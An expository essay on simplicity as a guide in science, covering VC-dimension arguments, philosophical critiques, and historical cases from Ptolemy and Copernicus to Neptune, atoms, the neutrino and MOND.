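In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) bases another defence on the mathematics of machine learning. A sequel (Sterkenburg, 2026) illustrates the setting with a program that must decide whether an underwater photograph shows a seabass. The program uses only the size of the main object and the brightness of the picture, so each photograph can be plotted as a point on a plane. The designer chooses a class of rules for dividing the plane, such as all straight lines. The program then picks the rule in that class that makes the fewest mistakes on photographs people have already labelled.

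The relevant kind of simplicity is a low *VC dimension*, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Three points at the corners of a triangle have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, each of which a straight line can produce. Four points always have a labelling that no straight line can produce. If they form a square, for example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3. A class with a very high VC dimension can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so a good fit is weak evidence that the fitted rule will do well on new photographs.

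Let V be the VC dimension and m the number of labelled photographs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class will have an error rate on future photographs that differs from its error rate on the labelled ones by no more than

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where c is a constant. At 95% confidence, raising V from 3 to 100 makes this margin about four times as wide. A designer who wants past performance to be informative about future performance therefore has a reason to choose a class with a low VC dimension. The result requires the photographs to be independent and to come from the same source, but it doesn't require the best rule to be simple.

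The result also doesn't guarantee that the class contains a good rule. If no straight line separates seabass from other things well, the program will find roughly the best line available, but it will still be a poor one. Taken to the extreme, the advice would be to use a class with only one rule, which would leave nothing to learn. How much to restrict the class depends on what the designer already knows about fish.

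The sequel deals with designers who don't know enough to choose one small class. They can arrange many classes in a sequence, each containing the one before, and penalise rules that appear only in the later, more flexible classes. Suppose there are 100 classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, again at 95% confidence. If the best rule belongs to the 25th class, the guaranteed margin is about 44% narrower than for someone who lumps all the rules together. If the best rule appears only in the 100th class, the margin is about 2% wider. Sterkenburg concludes that a preference for simple classes is a good bet even for someone who doesn't know whether the best rule is simple. It can help a lot, and does little harm if the world turns out to be complicated.

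This argument applies to classes of rules, but physicists usually want to compare individual theories. As Judea Pearl noted in 1978, the same guarantee would hold for an equally small collection of very complicated hypotheses. VC dimension can also differ from the number of adjustable parameters. The family of curves y = sin(αx) has only one parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points that can be labelled in every possible way by varying α. It is also hard to explain with this theory why neural networks with more parameters than data points often predict well.

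Kelly, whom Sterkenburg quotes, objects that arguments of this kind concern passive prediction, whereas people act on their theories and can change the process that produced the data. He would also prefer a link between simplicity and truth that didn't depend on noise. Sterkenburg accepts these points as limits of the whole framework.

Vapnik connected his work with that of Karl Popper, who had equated simplicity with testability. Two exact measurements determine a straight line, so a third can refute the hypothesis that a curve is straight, but refuting the hypothesis that it is a parabola takes at least four. Popper valued simple theories because they rule out more. The standard objection is that a theory can become more testable without becoming simpler. For example, adding a claim about Jupiter's mass to a theory of springs creates another way to refute the theory. Besides, being easy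 to refute is a reason to test a theory early, but not a reason to believe it.

### Simplicity as a stand-in for other facts

None of these arguments settles which theories should count as simple. Ordering curves by degree was natural in the polynomial example, but it would be a poor choice for the height of the tide in a harbour, because a low-degree polynomial fitted to tide measurements would soon give absurd predictions. The Moon and the Sun raise tides with known periods, so an oceanographer would start with a wave that repeats about every 12.4 hours and then add waves with other known periods.

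Norton argues that successful appeals to simplicity always stand in for background facts of this kind. Sterkenburg reports that Norton finds three such facts behind ordinary curve fitting: the measurements contain random errors of a particular sort, the variables and the family of curves suit the processes at work, and the curves that the scientist tries first correspond to stronger or more probable processes. When all three hold, starting with a straight line and adding terms is good advice, and it does not depend on a general principle that nature is simple.

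Norton also describes a way to cheat Akaike's criterion. Someone fits a parabola to data, freezes the third coefficient at its fitted value, and presents the result as a family with only two adjustable parameters. It fits exactly as well as the parabola and its penalty is smaller by 1, so the criterion selects it. A person can see the trick, but the formula contains only the fit and the number of parameters. Forster and Sober had raised a similar problem themselves. Sterkenburg answers that statistical guarantees apply only to families chosen before anyone sees the data.

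Sterkenburg thinks Norton's account is too coarse, because a method can be a clever strategy even when nobody knows whether its preferences match the facts. The example with 100 classes supports this, since the possible loss is small. But the gain is large only if the good rules come early in the sequence, and no theorem shows how to put them there. A physicist who puts short equations first relies either on facts about the domain, as Norton says, or on the record of earlier short equations.

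Elliott Sober also doubts that a single justification for parsimony covers every problem. In *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, Sober (2002) discusses one that applies when the goal is predictive accuracy. Others depend on facts about a particular subject. For example, biologists infer that birds had a common ancestor with wings, because otherwise wings would have had to evolve many times. If a trait has a 1% chance of evolving in any one lineage, a single origin in a shared ancestor is 100 times as probable as two separate origins. If the chance is 90%, the ratio is only about 1.1. So the more parsimonious history deserves much more confidence only if the trait rarely evolves.

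### Manski's objection

The economist Charles Manski complains that simplicity has no serious foundation as a sign of truth. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) apply this criticism to a proposal by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The proposal is to measure the intelligence of any agent, human or machine, by its average performance across all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that nobody has shown simple environments to be more likely. They add that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where elementary particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies. This last point doesn't count against Einstein, who expected the basic laws to be simple but not everything that obeys them.

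Forster, Kelly and Sterkenburg could accept the main criticism, because none of their arguments implies that a simple theory is probably true. Dominitz and Manski recognise this about Sterkenburg's argument, and grant that simplicity may be a useful idea in designing algorithms.

Manski raises another objection, which is harder to answer, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. He questions why scientists should choose just one of the hypotheses that fit the evidence when they could report what each plausible one predicts. An engineer who can't tell whether a spring's stretch is proportional to the load or includes a small extra term could calculate the stretch both ways and allow for the larger result. Defenders of simplicity can reply that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of data, so even someone who reports a range has to decide which ones to include.

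That reply helps only when new data could still distinguish between the hypotheses. Manski is mainly concerned with uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not remove. Akaike's criterion gives the same score to two theories that fit equally well and have the same number of parameters. Kelly's theorem requires hidden effects to show up eventually. Sterkenburg's guarantees concern errors on new data from the same source, and two theories that agree on all such data will make the same errors.

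## Planetary astronomy from Ptolemy to Newton

Sixteenth-century astronomers had to choose between two theories that fitted their data about equally well. Claudius Ptolemy, working in Alexandria in the second century AD, had proposed that the Sun and planets move around a stationary Earth. Nicolaus Copernicus, in *On the Revolutions* (1543), placed the Sun at the centre and made the Earth a planet. His eventual victory is probably the one people most often credit to simplicity. Simplicity did help him in one sense, but it misled him in another.

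### Ptolemy's circles

Planets normally drift eastward against the stars, but from time to time each of them stops, moves westward for some weeks, and then turns east again. Mars does this about every two years. To reproduce this *retrograde motion*, Ptolemy had each planet move around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travelled along a larger circle around the Earth, the *deferent*. On the inner side of its epicycle, the planet moves against the epicycle's direction of travel, so from the Earth it appears to go backwards.

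Planets also move faster in some parts of the sky than in others. Ptolemy therefore shifted the centre of the deferent slightly away from the Earth and added a third point, the *equant*, at the same distance on the far side of that centre. A line from the equant to the centre of the epicycle turns at a constant rate. The epicycle therefore appears from the Earth to move fastest where it is nearest.

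Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, explains why this works so well. An arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of an arrow from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. Each of these two arrows turns at its own rate, and adding two turning arrows gives a circle carried on a circle. Ptolemy's deferent for Mars is therefore Mars's real orbit, and the epicycle is the Earth's. For Venus and Mercury, whose orbits are smaller than the Earth's, the deferent is the Earth's orbit and the epicycle is the planet's. If the real orbits were perfect circles travelled at constant speed, Ptolemy's two circles would give every planet's direction exactly.

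Ptolemy cared about simplicity too. *The Criteria of Theories, Simplicity for Instance* discusses his principle of using "the simplest hypotheses possible" unless observations conflict with them. For the Sun, an off-centre circle and an epicycle gave the same results, and he chose the off-centre circle because it needs one motion instead of two. But the planets also wander north and south of the Sun's path, and he needed much more elaborate devices to describe this. He expected complaints that these devices were too complicated, and replied that people should not judge simplicity in the heavens by what looks simple on Earth, an argument that could excuse any amount of complexity.

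### The myth of the eighty circles

According to a popular story, medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles to epicycles until Ptolemy's system needed about 80 circles, and Copernicus cut the number to 34. Copernicus did claim in an early sketch of his theory that 34 circles were enough. *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* quotes his list: seven for Mercury, three for the Earth, four for the Moon and five for each of the other planets.

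The historian Owen Gingerich showed in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975) that the 80 circles are a myth. He recalculated the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables, which astronomers actually used, and found that they gave Mars, Jupiter and Saturn one epicycle each and kept nearly all of Ptolemy's numbers. He then used the tables to compute daily planetary positions for three centuries. The results agreed so closely with the leading almanac of the early 1500s that its maker must have used the same simple system.

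To compare the systems fairly, Gingerich counted only the circles that determine longitude, which is position along the Sun's yearly path through the stars. Ptolemy needed 15 and Copernicus 18, or 22 if the count includes the slow turning of some of the orbits. Other counting rules give different results. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* counts basic uniform motions for the whole system, and finds 43 in Ptolemy, compared with the 34 that Copernicus hoped would be enough but later had to exceed. The dispute was already under way in 1651, when the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli collected arguments about the Earth's motion. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011), a study of his collection, includes the Copernican claim to "fewer and simpler motions" and the reply that the number is the same either way.

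Copernicus needed so many circles because he rejected the equant. He believed that heavenly bodies must move uniformly in circles, and the equant made motion uniform only as seen from an off-centre point. He replaced it with an off-centre circle and a tiny extra epicycle, or epicyclet, for each planet. The University of Texas notes that this fits the real orbits slightly less well than Ptolemy's equant does. The physicist William Unruh writes in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* (Unruh, 2008) that Copernicus would have needed fewer epicycles than Ptolemy if he had kept the equant.

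Copernicus's predictions were no better than Ptolemaic ones. Almanacs from both before and after his book sometimes misplaced Mars by about 5°, ten times the width of the full Moon. Copernicus knew that the old tables were wrong. In *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus*, Gingerich identifies a note in Copernicus's hand that must date from 1504, recording that Mars was more than two degrees from its predicted place and Saturn a degree and a half. Yet Copernicus never gave such errors as a reason for proposing that the Earth moves, probably because he could have corrected them by adjusting the numbers in Ptolemy's system.

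### What the moving Earth made simpler

In Ptolemy's system, one circle in each planet's model turns in time with the Sun. *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (Timberlake 2013) describes the rule for simplified versions of the models. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. For Mercury and Venus, the centre of the epicycle always lies on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Ptolemy had no explanation for this link to the Sun, and his geometry would have worked just as well if Mars had gone around its epicycle at some other rate.

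If the Earth orbits the Sun, the coincidence disappears, because all five circles are the Earth's orbit. On this account, Mars seems to move backwards against the stars (retrograde motion) when the faster Earth overtakes it. The Earth passes between Mars and the Sun as it does so, which is why Mars always goes backwards when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, and why it is then at its closest and brightest. Copernicus used the same motion to explain why the backward arcs are larger for Mars than for Jupiter, and larger for Jupiter than for Saturn. He wrote that nature "frequently prefers to endow a single thing with many effects".

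The moving Earth also fixes the sizes of the orbits. Ptolemy could measure only angles, so he knew the ratio of each planet's epicycle to its deferent but not the size of either. He could have doubled both of Mars's circles without changing any prediction about the planet's direction. But if Mars's epicycle is the Earth's orbit, the ratio gives Mars's distance. Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars has 0.658 times the radius of its deferent, so Mars must be 1/0.658, or about 1.52, times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Rushkin did this calculation for all five planets.

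| Planet | Distance from the Sun implied by Ptolemy's numbers (Earth = 1) | Modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Venus | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Mars | 1.519 | 1.524 |
| Jupiter | 5.217 | 5.204 |
| Saturn | 9.231 | 9.582 |

For fourteen centuries, Ptolemy's data had been sufficient to draw a good scale map of the solar system. When Copernicus put the orbits on one scale, he also found that the planets were in order of speed, from Mercury, the innermost and fastest, to Saturn. He compared earlier astronomers' work to a figure assembled from the hands, feet and head of different people.

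A follower of Ptolemy could have made the coincidence a law by requiring that one circle in every planet's model follow the Sun. The two systems would then have had about the same number of adjustable parameters and made the same predictions of direction, so neither the Occam factor nor Akaike's criterion would have favoured Copernicus by much. But Copernicus didn't need the extra law, because the coincidence followed from his arrangement of the planets. This unification was the only clear sense in which his system was simpler.

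### Tycho's compromise

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose observations were the best before the telescope, wrote admiringly that Copernicus had avoided everything "superfluous or discordant" in Ptolemy. But he could not believe that the Earth, a "hulking, lazy body, unfit for motion", raced through space, and he also thought this contradicted the Bible. In his own system, which he had nearly worked out by 1578, the Sun and Moon circle the Earth, and the other planets circle the Sun.

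In Tycho's system, every distance and angle between the Sun, the Earth and the planets is the same as in Copernicus's. We can find the position of Mars relative to the Earth by adding the Sun's position relative to the Earth and Mars's position relative to the Sun, and the result is the same whichever body is at rest. Tycho could therefore explain retrograde motion and the sizes of the orbits as well as Copernicus could, using the Sun's yearly circle in place of the Earth's. So Copernicus's unified explanation of these facts, however persuasive, couldn't show that the Earth moves.

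In one respect, the evidence favored Tycho's system. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called *parallax*, but nobody could see such a shift. The naked eye can detect a shift of about one arcminute, or a sixtieth of a degree. To escape notice, the stars would have to be nearly 7,000 times as far away as the Sun, and so about 700 times as far away as Saturn. Copernicus accepted such a huge gap between Saturn and the stars, but Tycho had a reasonable case for rejecting it.

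Tycho also looked for evidence against Ptolemy. In the usual version of Ptolemy's system, Mars is always farther from Earth than the Sun is, but in Copernicus's and Tycho's systems it sometimes comes closer. Gingerich's *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse* describes how Tycho tried to measure the distance to Mars and failed because the solar system was about 20 times larger than anyone supposed.

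In 1610, Galileo began to observe the phases of Venus with a telescope. In Ptolemy's system, Venus stays between the Earth and the Sun's sphere, so we should never see its face fully lit. Galileo saw it go through a full set of phases, like the Moon, which meant that it orbited the Sun. Nobody could have made this observation in 1543. It could have contradicted Copernicus, but it supported him, and it supported Tycho just as strongly.

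### Kepler's solids and Kepler's ellipse

Johannes Kepler wanted to know why there were six planets, the number then known, and why they lay at their particular distances from the Sun. He thought he had found the answer in 1595, while teaching mathematics in Graz. There are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces are identical regular polygons, and six planets have five gaps between them. He imagined Saturn's sphere enclosing a cube, the cube enclosing Jupiter's sphere, and so on inwards to Mercury.

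Each solid fixes the ratio between the sphere around it and the sphere that just fits inside it. Kepler made every planet's sphere thick enough to contain both its nearest and its farthest distance from the Sun. Each solid therefore has to fill the gap between the outer planet at its nearest and the inner planet at its farthest. The table compares the solids' ratios, as listed in *Kepler's Platonic Model and Its Application to Exoplanetary Systems* (Wang, 2025), with ratios calculated from modern orbits.

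| Gap | Solid | Ratio required by the solid | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | Cube | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Jupiter to Mars | Tetrahedron | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Mars to Earth | Dodecahedron | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Earth to Venus | Icosahedron | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Venus to Mercury | Octahedron | 1.73 | 1.54 |

Kepler's theory of nested solids tempted him because it is beautiful, seems to have nothing to adjust, and has errors ranging from 1% to about 13%. However, the order of the solids can be changed. Five solids can be nested in 120 different orders, which give 30 different sequences of ratios, and this made a fairly close match easier to find.

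Kepler had also hoped that the solids would explain how far off-centre each orbit is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler*, Tycho's observations forced him to give this up and look for another explanation. He never abandoned the solids themselves, as the High Altitude Observatory's *Johannes Kepler* notes. They were supposed to explain why there were only six planets, but the discovery of Uranus in 1781 showed that there were more.

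Kepler joined Tycho in Prague and, after Tycho died in 1601, used his measurements to work out the orbit of Mars. Copernicus had referred the planets' motions to the centre of the Earth's orbit, but Kepler referred them to the Sun itself, because he thought that the Sun physically drove the planets. He also brought back the equant, which, as Unruh explains, reproduces an elliptical orbit and its changes of speed almost exactly if the ellipse is close to a circle.

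The remaining error was small, but Tycho's data could reveal it. Ptolemy had placed the equant and the Earth at equal distances from the deferent's centre. According to Rushkin, he did this partly "for the sake of simplicity". Rushkin calculates that the two distances should have been in the ratio 3 to 5. For Mars, making them equal causes an error of up to an eighth of a degree as seen from the Sun, about seven times the smallest angle the naked eye can detect.

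In 1609 Kepler published two laws that removed the error. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus (one of two special points inside the curve), and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Mars's orbit is less than half a percent narrower than it is long. An ellipse is still a more complex curve than a circle, because it needs an extra number, the eccentricity, to specify how elongated it is. But that number also determined both how far off-centre the Sun was and how much the planet's speed varied, so Kepler could discard the off-centre circles, equants and epicyclets. In 1619 he added a third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

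Astronomers could have kept uniform circles and matched the ellipse by adding more of them, because enough epicycles can approximate almost any repeating path. A circle is a simpler curve than an ellipse, but the whole model was simpler with ellipses once it had to fit Tycho's data.

### Newton's single force

Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and Isaac Newton explained them in the *Principia* (1687) by a force. The third law already contains the main clue. A body moving steadily in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at a rate of 4π²r/T². If T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet, then

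$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2} = \frac{4\pi^2}{k\,r^2}$$

So the Sun's pull must weaken as the square of the distance. Newton proved that a force of this kind also produces elliptical orbits, and that the equal-area law holds for any force that always points towards the Sun.

Newton then compared the Moon's acceleration with that of a falling apple. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker at the Moon than at the Earth's surface, which gives an acceleration of 9.8/3,600, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's distance and period give the same figure. Citing his rule against superfluous causes, Newton concluded that one force acts on both the apple and the Moon, whereas Aristotle's followers had thought that bodies in the heavens and on Earth obeyed different laws.

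Newton's theory also predicts that Kepler's laws are slightly wrong. Jupiter, for example, has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass and pulls on the Sun in return, which makes its period about two days shorter than the third law alone would imply. The planets also disturb one another's orbits. These corrections follow from the same force law and the planets' masses, whereas an astronomer using epicycles would have had to add a new device for each one.

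The force law also counted against Tycho's system. The Moon's motion implies that the Earth's gravity is so weak at the Sun's distance that a small body there would take about 570 years to orbit the Earth, whereas the Sun appears to take one year. In Newton's theory, the Earth and the Sun both orbit their common centre of mass, which is only about 450 kilometres from the Sun's centre. Timberlake notes that astronomers accepted Copernicus's arrangement in the eighteenth century because it fitted Newton's physics, although nobody had yet detected stellar parallax.

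Direct evidence that the Earth moves came about 40 years after the *Principia*, when James Bradley, while looking for parallax, found that each star appears to trace a small ellipse over a year, with a long axis of the same length for every star. This happens because the Earth's motion makes starlight seem to come from slightly ahead of us, as rain seems to slant towards someone who is running. Tycho's followers could have accommodated this only by giving all the stars a yearly motion in step with the Sun, the same kind of coincidence that Copernicus had removed from Ptolemy's system.

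### Which kind of simplicity won

The contest between Copernicus and Ptolemy meets all five conditions for a useful historical test. The theories were real rivals and fitted the data about equally well. Copernicus's theory was simpler in a definite sense, because it was more unified. Galileo's later observation decided between them and could have gone the other way. Astronomers still think the planets go around the Sun. The observation also tested the relevant feature, the unified arrangement that Copernicus and Tycho shared, rather than whether the Earth moves.

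But this success is weaker evidence for a physicist's sense of simplicity than it seems, because Copernicus saw simplicity in both uniform circular motion and a Sun-centred system. Gingerich examined 101 copies of *On the Revolutions* to see how its first readers understood it. Erasmus Reinhold, who turned the book into the standard planetary tables, wrote on his title page that the axiom of astronomy is uniform circular motion, and made few notes on the chapters about the Sun-centred system. Tycho copied the same motto into his own book. A careful reader in 1550 who trusted simplicity could easily have chosen uniform circular motion, which turned out to be wrong.

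The ellipse is a different kind of case, because Kepler's data ruled out the simpler circular models, so fit decided the matter without any need for a prior. The nested solids had no serious rival as an explanation of why there were six planets, so their failure shows that an elegant idea can be wrong, but not how often elegant theories are rejected in favor of less elegant ones. Newton's theory does not explain the number of planets or their spacing, which depend on how the solar system happened to form. Newton found simplicity in the law that governs the planets' motion rather than in their arrangement, where Kepler had looked for it.

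Newton's theory prevailed because it unified phenomena. One short law covered falling bodies, the Moon and the planets, and also accounted for the small departures from Kepler's laws. The theory needed more adjustable parameters than Kepler's, which used six numbers to specify a planet's orbit and its position on it. Newton needed an equivalent six as well as the planet's mass. His theory was also less parsimonious, because it added a force that acted across empty space, which many of his contemporaries found hard to accept. It remains an excellent approximation wherever gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light.

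## Unseen things: Neptune, Vulcan, atoms, the neutrino and dark matter

Under Newton's law of gravity, the pull of other planets causes small irregularities in a planet's motion. If an irregularity remains after astronomers account for every known body, they can either posit an unseen body or change the law. Positing a body makes the theory less parsimonious, while changing the law usually makes the law longer and so less simple syntactically. Physicists have since faced similar choices over heat, radioactivity and the rotation of galaxies.

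### Neptune and Vulcan

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that earlier observers had recorded it as a star, the first of them in 1690. No single orbit fitted both the old positions and the new ones. The error in Uranus's predicted position shrank almost to nothing around 1830 and then grew larger than ever (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). By the 1840s it was 50 to 100 arcseconds.

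To explain Uranus's irregular motion, astronomers suggested that the old observations were bad, that a comet had struck the planet, that a thin medium was slowing it, that it had a massive moon, that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun, or that an unknown planet was pulling on it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier wanted to leave the law of gravity alone until every other cause had failed. He pointed out that people had blamed the law before, and closer study had always proved them wrong (Laskar 2017, *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*). He ruled out the other candidates, which left the unknown planet.

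To locate Neptune, Urbain Le Verrier had to work out its orbit and mass while correcting the orbit of Uranus. A heavy planet far away has nearly the same effect as a lighter one closer in, so he needed a starting value for the distance. He took it from the Titius–Bode rule, a simple numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets that had correctly given the distance of Uranus. On 23 September 1846, the day his letter reached Berlin, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position. John Couch Adams had made similar calculations in England but hadn't published them.

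| | Le Verrier's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the Sun when discovered | 326.5° | 327.4° |
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.15 | 30.11 |
| Time to complete an orbit | 217 years | 165 years |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce cited the errors in Le Verrier's predicted orbit and called the discovery of Neptune a "happy accident". Le Verrier replied that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between about 1812 and 1842. The direction of the pull in those years was hard to get wrong, but he could place the planet too far away and compensate by giving it too much mass. His reply was convincing, but the Titius–Bode rule was still wrong, because it put the next planet after Uranus too far out, at almost 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

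Two or more unseen planets could also have disturbed Uranus. The philosophers Lina Jansson and Jonathan Tallant, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue for preferring one planet because several would be unlikely to move in the special ways needed to imitate its pull. This preference for fewer things follows from ordinary probability and doesn't assume that nature is simple.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) reports that he used 397 observations from Paris and 14 of Mercury crossing the Sun. Mercury's perihelion was advancing 38 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the known planets could explain. Simon Newcomb raised this figure to about 43 in 1882. If Venus were a tenth heavier, its pull would explain the excess, but it would also change the slow variation in the tilt of the Earth's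 axis by more than observations allowed. So Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet inside Mercury's orbit or a swarm of smaller bodies.

A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, soon wrote that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier called on him unannounced, questioned him and believed him. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan. But Le Verrier admitted that the object was too light to account for Mercury's motion, as *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) notes. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, which would have made it visible since antiquity. Astronomers kept looking during solar eclipses until 1908.

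The obvious change to the law of gravity also failed. In the 1890s Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the exponent is 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about 180° × δ per revolution, or 0.104 arcseconds for Hall's value. Mercury completes 415 revolutions per century, which gives the required 43 arcseconds. But the Moon completes 1,337, so its orbit would turn an extra 139 arcseconds per century, far more than observations allowed. Berche and Medina note in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) that the new exponent also spoiled the results for other planets. General relativity succeeded in 1915 because its correction shrinks quickly with distance from the Sun.

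The anomaly in Uranus's orbit contained more information than the one in Mercury's. The error for Uranus rose and fell over decades, and this pattern showed where the unseen planet had to be. Mercury's excess was a steady drift, described by a single number, and many different arrangements of matter could have produced it.

### Atoms

In the late nineteenth century, many chemists and physicists explained heat, pressure and chemical reactions by the behaviour of atoms, which nobody had observed. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that science should describe experience as economically as possible, and that the usefulness of atoms as a mental tool was no reason to believe they existed. His view is close to the razor of silence. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald went further and tried to base physics and chemistry on energy alone. Their position was reasonable at the time, because thermodynamics correctly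 described heat engines and chemical equilibrium without mentioning atoms.

The two views disagreed about *Brownian motion*, the ceaseless jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far molecular collisions should move a grain. Along any one direction, the average squared displacement after a time t is

$$\overline{x^2} = \frac{RT}{N}\,\frac{t}{3\pi\eta a}$$

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the liquid's viscosity, a the radius of the grain, and N Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance (18 grams of water, for example). In water at room temperature, a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically drift about seven times its own width in a minute. If matter were continuous, N would be infinite and the grain wouldn't move at all.

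Jean Perrin measured these displacements and got a value for N. He got another by measuring how quickly suspended grains thin out with height, as air does. In his book *Les Atomes* (1913) he listed thirteen estimates, including some from the blue of the sky, the radiation of hot bodies and the helium that radium produces. They all lay between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. By 1909 Ostwald had accepted atoms, partly because of Perrin's work, but Mach apparently never did.

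Someone who rejected atoms could still have described each phenomenon with its own coefficient, but would have had no reason to expect the thirteen coefficients to agree. If each of the other twelve independently had a one-in-ten chance of falling in the same range as the first, the chance that all of them would do so would be one in a trillion. Unification correctly favoured atoms, although parsimony had counted against them.

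Accepting atoms also meant revising the second law of thermodynamics. A grain in Brownian motion sometimes rises against gravity using heat from the water around it, which the strict form of the law forbids. If matter consists of atoms, the law holds only on average, although the exceptions are far too small to notice in anything visible without a microscope.

### The neutrino

In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else comes out, every electron from a given kind of nucleus should carry the same energy, equal to the difference between the nucleus's energy before and after. In 1914 James Chadwick found a continuous range of energies instead. One possible explanation was that all the electrons started with the maximum energy and lost some of it on the way out. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by trapping the heat from a radioactive sample. The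 maximum for a single electron was about 1.05 million electronvolts, but they found only about 0.35 million per decay, so two-thirds of the expected energy was missing.

In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed, as a "desperate remedy", that an unseen, electrically neutral particle carried away the energy that seemed to be missing in beta decay. Niels Bohr thought that energy might be conserved only on average. Bohr's idea was more parsimonious because it required no new particle, and it had a precedent, since atomic theory had already turned the second law of thermodynamics into a statement about averages. But it explained less, because Pauli's particle could also account for a discrepancy in *spin*, a property of particles that resembles rotation.

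The proposals also led to different predictions. Pauli's particle could carry away almost no energy but never a negative amount, so no electron could have more energy than the decay released. If energy were conserved only on average, some electrons should exceed that limit. Measurements in 1933 and 1934 indicated a sharp upper limit at the energy Pauli's idea implied. Enrico Fermi then used the particle, which had come to be called the neutrino, in a theory that predicted how the electrons' energies would be distributed below the limit. Bohr gave up his proposal in 1936.

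In 1934, before anyone had detected a neutrino, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that one could pass through an enormous thickness of solid matter, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos in 1956, beside a nuclear reactor in South Carolina that produced them in vast numbers. Occasionally a neutrino struck a proton and turned it into a neutron and a positron, which gave two flashes of light a few millionths of a second apart. The experiment recorded about three such events per hour.

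Physicists assumed that each decay emits one neutrino, rather than ten that each carry a tenth of the missing spin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Nolan defends this choice by pointing out that no experiment had ever found so small an amount of spin missing. The one-neutrino hypothesis can explain this by supposing that no particles with so little spin exist, whereas the ten-neutrino hypothesis needs an extra rule that the ten always appear together. As with Neptune, the smaller number was preferable because it explained more. Assuming the smallest number worked less well for the types of neutrino, since physicists later discovered two more.

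### Dark matter or a different law of gravity

In 1933 Fritz Zwicky found that galaxies in the Coma cluster were moving too fast for the gravity of their visible matter to hold them together. *Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?* (Antoniou 2025) describes further anomalies that astronomers found in the 1960s and 1970s. The best known is that gas well outside the visible part of a spiral galaxy orbits at nearly the same speed whatever its distance from the centre. Gas four times as far out should orbit half as fast, just as distant planets move more slowly than near ones.

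Most astronomers explain this by adding *dark matter*, which gives off no light and affects ordinary matter almost entirely through gravity. Each galaxy sits in a large halo of it, whose mass and shape astronomers adjust to fit the observed speeds. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. In his theory, *modified Newtonian dynamics* (MOND), Newton's law fails at accelerations below a new constant of nature, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. If Newton's law gives an acceleration g far below a₀, the real acceleration is √(g a₀). For an orbit of radius r around a mass M, g is GM/r², where G is Newton's constant, and the acceleration of a body moving in a circle at speed v is v²/r. Therefore

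$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{\sqrt{GMa_0}}{r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v^4 = GMa_0$$

The radius cancels out, so the speed is the same at every distance. The formula also gives that speed, which should be 200 kilometres per second for gas orbiting a galaxy with 100 billion Suns' worth of ordinary matter.

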